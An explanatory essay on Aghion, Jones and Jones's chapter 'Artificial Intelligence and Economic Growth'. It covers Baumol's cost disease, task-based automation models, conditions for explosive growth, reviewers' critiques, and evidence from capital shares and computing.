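# Aghion, Jones and Jones on artificial intelligence, Baumol's cost disease and economic growth

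## The chapter and its model of an economy with essential tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, uses economic theory to study how growth and incomes change as machines take over more human work. It treats AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Its main theme is that growth may depend on activities that are essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

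Aghion, of the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr (Bryan 2025, *A Nobel for Innovation*). Benjamin Jones is at Northwestern University and Charles Jones at Stanford. The three presented the paper in Toronto on 14 September 2017, at the first conference on the economics of AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The conference programme lists Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia as discussant (NBER 2017, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) write in *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"* that the conference's purpose was to set a research agenda for economists who work on AI. The paper came out as an NBER working paper in October 2017 and as a book chapter in 2019.

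The chapter is mostly a set of questions, with models for studying them. Aghion, Jones and Jones ask how growth responds if AI automates more of the production of goods and services, and why growth rates and the division of income between labour and capital barely moved in the twentieth century even though automation continued throughout it. They also ask what changes when AI automates research, whether growth could then explode, and how AI might affect firms. Their model of production deals with the first two questions, and they build the rest of their growth theory on it.

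### Baumol's cost disease

The model's central idea is fifty years older than the chapter and comes from William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which sorted economic activities into two kinds. In manufacturing and similar activities, labour is only a means to a product, and output per hour rises year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour more or less is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and listeners would not want the players to save time by playing it faster.

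Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in factories and half in schools, and each produces one unit of goods or lessons a year. Factory productivity then grows by 2% a year while teaching productivity stays the same. Wages in the two sectors have to rise roughly together, or teachers would leave for the factories, so pay rises by 2% a year in both. Factory workers' higher output offsets their raises, so the cost of a manufactured good stays flat. Teachers produce no more lessons than before, so the cost of a lesson rises by 2% a year. Relative to manufactured goods, a lesson costs twice as much after 35 years as it did at the start, and four times as much after 70.

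If buyers insist on the old mix of one lesson per manufactured good, workers have to move into teaching. Of the 100 workers, 67 teach after 35 years and 80 after 70. Teaching takes the same percentages of total spending, because labour is the only cost in the example. Growth in total output also slows, from 1% a year at the start to 0.4% after 70 years, and keeps falling towards zero even though factory productivity keeps growing at 2%. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving activities take a growing share of spending as fast-improving ones become cheaper.

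But buyers may instead keep dividing their spending between the two products in fixed proportions. In that case teaching never takes over the economy. Lessons become rare relative to goods, which is roughly what Baumol thought had happened to hand-worked furniture and the running of stately homes.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which relative quantities change when relative prices change by 1%. Buyers who insist on a fixed mix have a σ of zero. When σ is 1, spending shares stay the same however prices change. When σ is below 1, people cut back so little on a good that has become more expensive that its share of spending rises, and the cost disease occurs.

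### The puzzle of stable growth

Before the chapter, the standard simple model of automation had σ = 1. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled innovations that reduce the need for labour and raise the need for capital. Aghion and colleagues restate the model in terms of tasks, meaning the many activities that an economy must combine to produce output. One unit of labour does one unit of a task. Once someone has automated the task, one unit of capital can do it instead. Total output is then

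Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) reflects how many tasks machines do, weighted by how much those tasks matter. It is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software.

If A grows at a rate g and people invest a constant fraction of output, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). The division by 1 − α arises because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. This feedback is stronger when capital can do more of the tasks. With g at 1% a year, output per worker grows at 1.5% a year if α is one third, 2% if it is one half, and 10% if it is nine tenths.

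So in Zeira's model, continuing automation should have kept raising both the growth rate and the capital share. The record of the industrial era looks different. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a roughly constant long-run growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labour share as the two regularities underlying much of modern growth theory. These regularities, called the Kaldor facts after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, are approximations, and the capital share in particular has moved in recent decades. But the twentieth-century American record shows nothing like the steady climb that Zeira's equation implies.

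As one solution, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already suggested that people might invent new tasks for labour as quickly as they automate old ones, which would keep the automated share constant. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the list of tasks fixed, let the automated share rise, and change σ.

### Output when people still do some of the tasks

In their model σ is below 1, so tasks are complements, and plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) illustrate this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with an economy that has a finite list of tasks. If the output of every task but one becomes infinite, total output stays finite and equals the amount of the remaining task. Tasks that limit total output in this way are weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the everyday example of computers that invert matrices very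 quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Let β (beta) be the automated share, the fraction of tasks that capital does. The production function is

Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, a negative number whenever σ is below 1. (The printed chapter gives the sign of ρ wrongly in places, and Charles Jones keeps a corrected copy online.)

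The formula looks worse than it is. The first term in the brackets is the contribution of the automated tasks, across which the economy's capital spreads evenly, K/β to each. The second term is the contribution of the tasks that people do, with L/(1 − β) units of labour on each. The outer exponent turns the sum back into units of output, and A scales everything up or down. At σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, the whole thing reduces to

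Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L].

The two fractions in the denominator act as drags on output, one from the machine tasks and one from the human tasks. Piling up capital shrinks the first drag to nothing and leaves the second exactly where it was. Even with unlimited capital, therefore, output cannot exceed A·L/(1 − β)². For any σ below 1 the ceiling is

A · L · (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times A·L when machines do half the tasks, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. These ceilings are finite, which supports the sceptical view, but they are also enormous, and they rise fastest as the last human tasks are automated. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies the ceiling by 100, whereas raising it from zero to 50% multiplies it by 4.

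How close an economy gets to its ceiling depends on how much capital it has. The table sets A and L at 1 and σ at 0.5.

| Automated share (β) | Capital (K) | Output (Y) | Capital share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 50% | 100 | 3.96 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 89% |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 45% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 93 | 7% |

With half the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in capital does not quite double output. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90%, with capital held at 10 units, triples output. Automation raises output only if the economy has more capital for each automated task than labour for each human one, because automating another task then frees labour, the scarcer input.

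### A race between automation and falling prices

The last column of the table shows two opposing effects on the capital share. Automation raises it because income from tasks that people used to do now goes to capital. Capital accumulation lowers it by making automated tasks cheaper, since with σ below 1 buyers do not increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price. The share of spending on automated tasks, which equals the capital share in this model, therefore falls.

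For σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income is (β/(1−β))² × L/K. Raising the automated share, β, from 50% to 60% multiplies that ratio by 2.25, and capital per worker must then grow by the same factor to return the ratio to its earlier level. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of capital per worker. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough about how automation comes about to settle this from theory.

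The race between automation and Baumol's cost disease could explain what happened in agriculture and manufacturing. Both automated heavily, had fast productivity growth, and shrank as a share of the economy. Capital's share of income can rise within such industries while the industries themselves shrink as a share of the economy, and the two effects can roughly cancel out in capital's share of national income. Measured capital shares in particular industries provide a test of this explanation.

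### Steady growth with nearly every task automated

Aghion and colleagues also show that the two forces can balance even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. If A stays constant and engineers each year automate 1% of the tasks that people still do, then starting from no automation, machines do about 63% of tasks after 100 years, 95% after 300 and over 99% after 500, but never all of them.

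With σ at 0.5, this economy ends up growing at 2% a year, even though neither workers nor machines ever get better at any task. Half of that growth comes from the same number of workers doing 1% fewer tasks each year, so that each remaining task gets about 1% more labour. The other half comes from having fewer weak links to hold back total output. In general, if engineers automate a fraction θ (theta) of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth is θ/(1 − σ).

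The capital share also becomes constant in the long run. If 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, investment must equal 7% of the stock for it to grow at 2% as well. Investing 21% of output therefore supports a capital stock worth three years of output. With σ at 0.5 and A set at 1, the long-run capital share is one divided by that figure, or one third, and labour receives the other two thirds of national income. After 500 years the whole workforce is doing less than 1% of the tasks, but it still earns most of the income because the automated tasks have become so cheap.

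When σ is below 1, automation works like an improvement in labour combined with a slight dilution of capital, because it spreads the machines over more tasks and gathers the workers onto fewer. Aghion and colleagues point out that this is odd, since one would expect automation to work like an improvement in capital. The result resolves a difficulty raised by Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 proof that, in standard models, steady growth with stable income shares requires technical progress to act as though it multiplied the number of workers. Taken literally, the proof suggests that people work ever faster beside machines that never change, which is an absurd picture of industrial history. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in a review of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. He thought the model resolved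 the difficulty so neatly that it belonged in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory. The model is a reasonable stylised account of past automation, and it implies that nearly complete automation could leave growth and income shares much as they are. Trammell called this a powerful argument for expecting more of the same from AI in the foreseeable future.

### What the steady case takes for granted

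The argument depends on a narrow special case in which automation is the only kind of technical progress. Farmers went from the plough to the tractor, the combine harvester and then satellite guidance, and most of those steps improved a task that was already mechanised. When A grows too, the balance generally no longer holds, and either the growth rate or the capital share tends to rise over time. In one of the chapter's simulations, A grows by 2% a year and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps the capital share constant. Growth then accelerates, much as it would in Zeira's model.

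Aghion and colleagues suggest two repairs. In the first, machines improve at exactly the rate at which automation dilutes capital, though they could not fully explain why the two rates would match. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later built a model in which something like this happens. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, automation raises the capital share, better machines lower it, and steady growth can emerge with automation far from complete. The second repair is a simulation in which automation switches on and off every thirty years, producing vaguely realistic fluctuations in growth rates and capital shares. Trammell found this rather ad hoc, which seems fair, since growth fluctuates in the simulation because automation is assumed to.

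The model assumes that a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, rather than deriving the pace from anyone's decisions. The weak-link result also depends on that fraction being modest. With 21% investment and 5% depreciation, capital in the example cannot grow faster than 16% a year in the long run. If more than about 8% of the remaining tasks were automated each year, the labour side of the economy would grow faster than capital. Capital would become the scarce input, its share of income would approach 100%, and growth would settle at 16%. The chapter covers this possibility, which Restrepo worked out, only in a footnote. It deserves more space for anyone who expects AI to automate work quickly, because fast enough automation can undo the weak-link result without any change in σ.

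The chapter also assumes throughout that people invest a constant fraction of output. Seth Benzell (2023) made the most substantial objection to this in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, arguing that neither of the usual theories of saving supports it. In models with overlapping generations, young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they own. Automation moves income from wages to capital, and therefore from the young to the old, so less of it goes into new machines. In work with colleagues in 2015, Benzell had found cases where the loss of investment outweighs the gain in productivity and leaves later generations poorer, an outcome that a model with a fixed saving rate cannot produce.

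In the worked example, if investment drops from 21% of output to 14%, the capital stock falls from three years of output to two, and the capital share rises from one third to one half. That takes still more income away from the young savers, so the effect reinforces itself. Output ends up a quarter lower than it otherwise would be but still grows at 2%. Long-run growth would slow only if investment fell below 7% of output. Unless saving collapses, Benzell's objection therefore mainly concerns how rich people are and who gets the income, and much less the growth rate.

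It is also unclear whether saving would fall. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mostly on capital income currently save more than people who live mostly on wages, in which case automation could raise investment. Aghion and his co-authors told the two reviewers that they agreed with all of their points, and did not defend the constant rate. The Unjournal published their reply alongside the reviews.

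## The theoretical conditions for explosive growth

The model of production takes improvements in technology as given. To ask whether growth could explode, Aghion and colleagues have to explain where those improvements come from. They model research as they modelled production, as a set of tasks, such as running experiments, sequencing genomes, analysing data and ordering supplies. Machines already do some of these tasks.

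The idea production function describes how fast all this work yields new technology:

growth rate of A = R / A^(1−φ)

R is research effort, which combines the work of people and machines as the production function does for goods. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new knowledge. If φ is 1, a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, constant growth takes ever more research, because new ideas become harder to find. At φ = 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology doubles the effort needed for each further 1% of growth. At φ = −1, the same improvement multiplies that effort by 16.

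### Partial automation of research

Suppose people still make all the goods, σ is 0.5 in research, and laboratories automate half of their research tasks and then stop. As machines accumulate, the tasks left to researchers increasingly limit research effort. It can rise to at most four times what the researchers could manage alone, by the same formula that caps output in the production model. After that, it grows only as fast as the number of researchers.

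If that number grows by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year in the long run, with or without the automation. With machines already abundant, the fourfold rise in effort immediately lifts growth to 8%. Growth then falls to 3.7% after 50 years and 2.8% after 100, and keeps falling towards 2%. Economists call this a level effect, and in this example it leaves technology 16 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

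The gain is temporary only because σ and φ are both below 1. If φ were 1, the same step would raise growth permanently. The same would happen if σ were 1, because capital, which grows with the economy, would become permanently more important in research. If σ were above 1, growth in the model would explode even without automation, because machines could make up for a shortage of researchers. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

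Automation that continues is different. If laboratories automate a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, technology grows in the long run at

g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ),

where g_S is growth in the number of researchers and g_C is the gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year makes g_C equal to 2% when σ is 0.5. A constant number of researchers can then sustain 4% growth at φ = 0.5. In the 1995 model by Charles Jones on which this one builds, g_C is zero, so lasting growth ultimately needs a growing population. Here automation can take over that role.

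The formula also holds only if there are enough machines for the newly automated tasks. Aghion and colleagues say many parameter values satisfy this condition. With a constant population, φ must be above zero to meet it. If φ is below zero, capital doesn't keep up, machines become the scarce input in research, and growth fades however fast tasks are automated, as long as people still make the goods.

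Trammell also found this part of the chapter incomplete because the model takes the pace of research automation as given, though automation presumably results from better technology. If automation instead depends on technology, growth becomes explosive for some parameter values, a case that Aghion and colleagues do not discuss.

### Two kinds of explosion

Futurists use the word "singularity" for different events, so Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, as predicting Type I.

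Infinite output is impossible, but Trammell thinks this does not invalidate models that predict it. Economists routinely use models of exponential growth, which cannot physically last forever either. A singularity in a model means that growth should accelerate sharply until something outside the model stops it.

Four examples in the chapter produce explosions. In the first, machines do every task in the production of goods, so that output is simply

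Y = AK.

No human tasks remain to limit output, and capital can build more capital. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ (delta) of the capital stock wears out each year, output grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A. The growth rate is constant if A is constant, but if A grows, it rises without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

Explosive growth need not develop quickly. Suppose an economy invests 21% of its output, capital depreciates by 5% a year, and each machine initially produces a third of its own cost a year. If technology, A, improves by 1% a year, output grows by 3% a year at the start, 10% after 70 years, 24% after 140 and 53% after 210. Trammell adds that A does not have to grow exponentially for the growth rate to keep rising. A constant number of human researchers, finding ideas ever more slowly, would still raise A without limit, and the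 growth rate of output would rise without limit too.

The second example automates research completely and leaves the production of goods to people. Research effort then depends only on capital. Since people invest part of what they produce, better technology leads to more capital, which leads to better technology. Aghion and colleagues simplify by letting the level of technology, A, stand in for capital, so that technology grows at the rate A^φ. For any φ above zero, this produces a Type II explosion after a time equal to 1/(φ × initial growth rate).

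With growth starting at 2% a year, the singularity comes after 100 years if φ is 0.5 and after 500 years if φ is 0.1. Growth rises slowly for most of that time. At φ = 0.5, it is 4% after 50 years, 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. Growth stays constant if φ is zero and slows down if φ is negative.

The explosion also occurs in the full model, without the simplification. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, and multiplying their growth rates cancels out capital and leaves a constant times A^φ. The growth rate of technology must therefore rise at least as fast as A^(φ/2), which is enough for a singularity.

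The form of the equation matters more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives examples in which growth accelerates without limit but output stays finite at every date. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, the explosion is only Type I. A singularity also requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. If every new generation of technology takes at least a month to build and put to use, output is finite at every date, however large the improvements become. This is a good reason to put little weight on the calculated dates, but growth could still accelerate enormously before the loop reaches its minimum time.

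Automating goods production and automating research thus have unequal effects on growth. In their review of later models, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically on its own, whereas fully automating research might not.

### Explosion with some tasks left to people

The third example sets σ at 1, as in Zeira's model, so that no task is a weak link. Let α be the automated share of goods production, b the automated share of research, and η (eta) the exponent on technology in the production of goods. (The chapter calls this exponent σ, a letter already in use here for the elasticity of substitution.) A Type II explosion occurs if

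γ = ηb / ((1 − α)(1 − φ))

is greater than 1.

γ (gamma) measures the strength of the feedback between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by η/(1 − α) per cent, and a 1% rise in the capital stock eventually raises technology by b/(1 − φ) per cent. Multiplying the two gives γ. With α, b and φ all at one half, γ is 2η, so η must exceed one half for growth to explode. If η is 1, an initial 1% gain in technology leads to a further gain of 2%, then 4%, and growth explodes. If η is 0.4, the further gains are 0.8%, then 0.64%, and they shrink towards zero. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends this kind of condition to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector helps the others and higher output funds more research.

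The condition is correct, but its published proof was faulty because the last step does not follow from the one before. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, as Charles Jones recounts in a note, *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). Jones had long suspected that a cleaner argument existed and thought that finding it would be an excellent test for AI models. In December 2025 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a short proof. This proof replaces capital with K^(1−α) and technology with A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation and leaves two quantities that drive each other's growth. The exponents in the new equations multiply to γ.

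Low values of φ raise the amount of automation needed for an explosion, but they never rule it out. The table assumes that η is 1 and that the automated share is the same in goods and research.

| φ | Automated share above which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 67% |
| −3 | 80% |
| −9 | 91% |

Trammell concluded that if machines can do everything in both goods production and research, a Type II explosion follows however fast ideas get harder to find. The value of σ in the production function no longer matters, because a shortage of labour cannot hold back an economy that needs none. He thought this could have been the chapter's headline result, and complained that it was "not even quite stated, let alone emphasized".

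That criticism is fair. A reader who stopped at the second example would conclude that everything depends on whether φ is above zero, but that is true only if people still make the goods. Aghion and colleagues did not dispute the criticism, and explained in their reply that the chapter's wide scope grew out of the conference they wrote it for.

### Superintelligence and physical work

Many futurists expect an AI to improve itself first and the economy to follow. The fourth example models this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows the same growth equation as technology in the second example. If the exponent is positive, the AI's intelligence therefore becomes infinite at a finite date.

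Output need not explode even if intelligence does. If physical tasks make up half of all tasks and σ is 0.5, infinite productivity at cognitive tasks can at most quadruple output, even after everyone moves to physical work. For output to explode, the superintelligence must also speed up progress at physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues model this with an equation that sets the rate of physical innovation equal to a positive power of intelligence times a contribution from capital and labour.

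That equation more or less assumes its conclusion, because it lets unlimited thought make up for any shortage of laboratories, materials or time for experiments. This amounts to setting σ at 1 within research. If thinking and experimenting are complements, as tasks are in the rest of the chapter, infinite intelligence can produce only as much physical innovation as its experiments allow. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their equations may not be the right ones, and suggest an alternative in which physical productivity has a fixed upper limit.

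### Four obstacles

After its examples, the chapter gives four reasons why growth might not explode. The simplest is that some essential tasks may be impossible to automate. If σ is below 1, a fixed share of tasks that only people can do is enough to prevent an explosion, though growth may still be faster than before.

Ideas may also run out. Economists have two explanations for why research gets harder. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn to reach the frontier, which might not limit an AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where AI might be better at catching the fish but cannot add more.

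Aghion, Jones and Jones present the second explanation as an obstacle even to complete automation. It remains an obstacle when only research is completely automated. But when machines make the goods as well, capital grows fast enough to overcome any fixed value of φ, as Trammell's reading of the third example shows. To prevent an explosion, ideas would have to run out entirely, so that A had an upper limit. Even then, output would keep growing at sA − δ, which could be high if machines had become good at building machines before ideas ran out.

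Physical limits are harder to escape. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. If σ is below 1, then even with infinite productivity at most tasks, output still depends on the tasks that physical laws constrain. Aghion and colleagues cite computing as a reason for caution, since its extraordinary progress has not accelerated economic growth.

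But even if there is a limit to how efficient a power station can be, machines can still build more of them. If machines can do the stubborn tasks even badly, output can keep growing as capital accumulates. Output would face a firm ceiling only if an essential input, such as land or energy, were in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a ceiling to limit growth soon, noting that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth.

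They also work out a milder case, in which land is in fixed supply but its share of income stays at 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, full automation of production then raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20%. Output would double about every three and a half years, but growth would not accelerate without limit, so this is not an explosion in the chapter's sense.

The last obstacle is that firms may lose their incentive to do research. They pay for it because a successful product earns profits until a better one replaces it. In the model in the chapter's appendix, each innovation has two steps. Machines can speed up the first, the arrival of a new general technology, but people have to develop the product that uses it. As the first step becomes instantaneous, new products displace old ones so quickly that human research is no longer profitable, so firms stop doing it and growth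 dies out.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails if machines can do the second step too. They add that if speeding up the first step costs money, firms would lose the incentive to pay for it before growth stopped altogether. Full automation therefore removes two obstacles, the tasks that only humans can do and the incentives of human researchers. Physical limits still apply, and running out of ideas is still an obstacle if ideas run out completely or if people still make the goods.

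### An explosion within AI research

All of these examples let capital accumulate, but an AI company whose research sped up over a few months could not build many new data centres in that time. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the chapter's task model with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computer chips to examine whether better software alone could keep accelerating AI progress.

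Software can improve in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. The production model's cap on output becomes a cap on research effort, set by the number of researchers and the share of research tasks that are automated.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. AI can do half the tasks, and σ is 0.5. Total research effort then equals that of 360 people. If efficiency improves tenfold, the chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers, but total effort rises only to 396 because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. If AI instead becomes capable of 90% of the tasks, effort rises to 1,000, and further automation adds nothing because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. If both improvements happen, effort rises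 to about 5,300.

An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and the cap to keep improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double each of them. If either falls short, progress eventually stops accelerating.

Tadepalli's model can produce a singularity in AI technology even though σ is below 1 and people always keep some of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues had concluded that with σ below 1 an explosion seems to require complete automation. Tadepalli gets a different result by making the automated share of tasks rise as technology improves, the feedback that Trammell found missing from the chapter. The human tasks remain essential, but their share shrinks quickly enough that they don't stop the acceleration.

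Tadepalli then estimates both rates from recent AI progress. The main evidence for efficiency is how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given test score has fallen. The main evidence for capability is the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Each doubling of research effort appears to make AI about 2.1 times as efficient and to raise the cap about elevenfold. On these estimates, capability clears its threshold easily and efficiency only barely. In simulations that vary the inputs across plausible ranges, both conditions hold 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of cases.

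Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten between sources. The model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which could be another weak link and would make an explosion harder. On the other hand, the automated share never reaches 100% in the model, so it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over the research completely.

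## What economic data say about the model's key quantities

Whether weak links hold growth down depends mainly on σ, φ and how fast machines take over tasks. Economists can't observe any of these directly. Aghion and colleagues looked for signs of automation in the capital shares of individual industries. National statistics report these shares, and in the model they can rise even while the national capital share holds steady.

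### Capital shares and robots

The American data partly fit this. After about 2000, the capital share rose in many industries, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. In education, health and government, it has stayed flat or risen only slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that the chapter does not explain.

Carmakers ought to show the effect most clearly, since they installed more than 56% of the new industrial robots bought in 2014, while the next largest buyers, makers of computers and electronics, installed less than 12%. In transport equipment, which includes cars, the capital share rose strongly in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen in Italy and the United Kingdom since 1995. Across American industries, robot adoption between 2004 and 2014 was barely correlated with changes in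 the capital share. Aghion and colleagues also cite a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found no systematic relationship between robot adoption and the capital share from 1993 to 2007, although robots were associated with higher labour productivity.

The lack of correlation between robot adoption and changes in the capital share is only weak evidence against the model. Robots are a small part of the capital stock, and in the model automation raises the capital share while cheaper machines lower it, so an industry could automate heavily without its capital share changing. For the same reasons, the industries where the share did rise provide little support for the model.

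The rise in the capital share may also have other causes. Aghion and colleagues mention higher markups, changes in union membership and the growth of "superstar" firms with high capital shares. Benzell suggested in his review that profits may have risen rather than the return on capital. Statisticians often count whatever is left after firms have paid their workers as capital income, so a firm that gains market power and raises its prices can push up the measured capital share without buying more machines.

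Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, split changes in American labour demand into losses from automation, gains from new tasks for people, and the effects of productivity growth. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. However, they infer displacement largely from movements in labour's share of income, so here too a rise in profits could be mistaken for automation.

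### Computing as a test of weak links

Computers are a better test because no other machine has improved so much. Even so, growth did not accelerate. If σ were above 1, buyers would have spent a growing share of their income on computing as its price fell. If σ is below 1, that share should fall unless computers spread to new tasks quickly enough to offset the lower prices.

Jones and Tonetti chart the share of income in American private business that goes to information technology, starting in 1985. During the boom of the late 1990s, the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now widespread.

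This fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, because the spread of computers to new tasks should only have raised the share, but it is much weaker evidence of how far below. Suppose that computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000. If computers took over no new tasks, a σ of about 0.85 would explain the fall from 4.3% to 3.0%. If σ were 0.3, the price change alone would have cut the share to about 0.9%, so computers must have taken over enough new tasks to more than triple it. Data on the share alone are consistent with both histories.

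The difference matters a great deal for growth. Jones and Tonetti show that making a fixed set of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of income that those tasks earned beforehand. With s at 4.3%, infinitely productive computing would have raised output by 2% if σ were 0.3, and by 28% if it were 0.85. Either way the gain is finite and happens once, which is how computers could improve so much without a growth explosion.

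Computing may have contributed substantially to growth without raising the growth rate. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for well over a century, and Charles Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept that rate from falling. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, similarly point out that the current growth trend already includes fading gains from earlier information technology, so AI has to contribute more than those gains did before growth speeds up.

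### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that contribution for automation as a whole. They use data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture over nearly the same period, and on four industries since 1987. Their model resembles the chapter's, except that people and machines can each get better at individual tasks.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that more capital and labour do not explain. In private business it was 1.2% a year. A standard calculation divides this into improvements that act like extra labour and improvements that act like extra capital. The labour part grew by 2.3% a year, and the capital part shrank by 1.0% a year. Alwyn Young found the same pattern in 2025.

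The second number can't be taken at face value, because it would mean that machines have been getting worse since 1950. The chapter's model offers an explanation, which is that automation dilutes capital. This is probably the model's best empirical support. The calculation hardly depends on σ as long as income shares are fairly stable, and it requires no estimate of how fast automation happened.

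The next step does require one, and no official statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks necessary for production in each sector and estimate which of them machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. On average, firms then automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 4.2% in the computer industry and 1.6% in retail.

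With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks raises the labour part of productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. That is slightly more than the 2.3% in the data, which leaves nothing for people getting better at their tasks or for any other source of growth. Practically all TFP growth must then come from machines improving faster than people. Since capital earns 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector that Jones and Tonetti examined.

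These are minimum figures if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, newly automated tasks have above-average labour costs. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms mostly automated tasks that used little labour, the true gap could be smaller.

In this account, automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If it improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster, its productivity relative to the worker's doubles in 20 years.

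Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero, instead of 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. This assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same pace without new uses for them, so the result is better read as a breakdown of past growth than as a realistic alternative history.

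The 87% is also sensitive to σ. It falls to 57% when σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% when σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that without further automation, productivity would have fallen for seven decades, with people and all other sources of growth together getting worse by 0.9% a year. That is hard to believe, which suggests that either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rates are too high.

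The automation rates matter even more. If the true rates were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would become negative. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. By contrast, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, who assumed that workers never get better at their tasks, found that the average productivity of machines in American manufacturing had barely grown since 1960.

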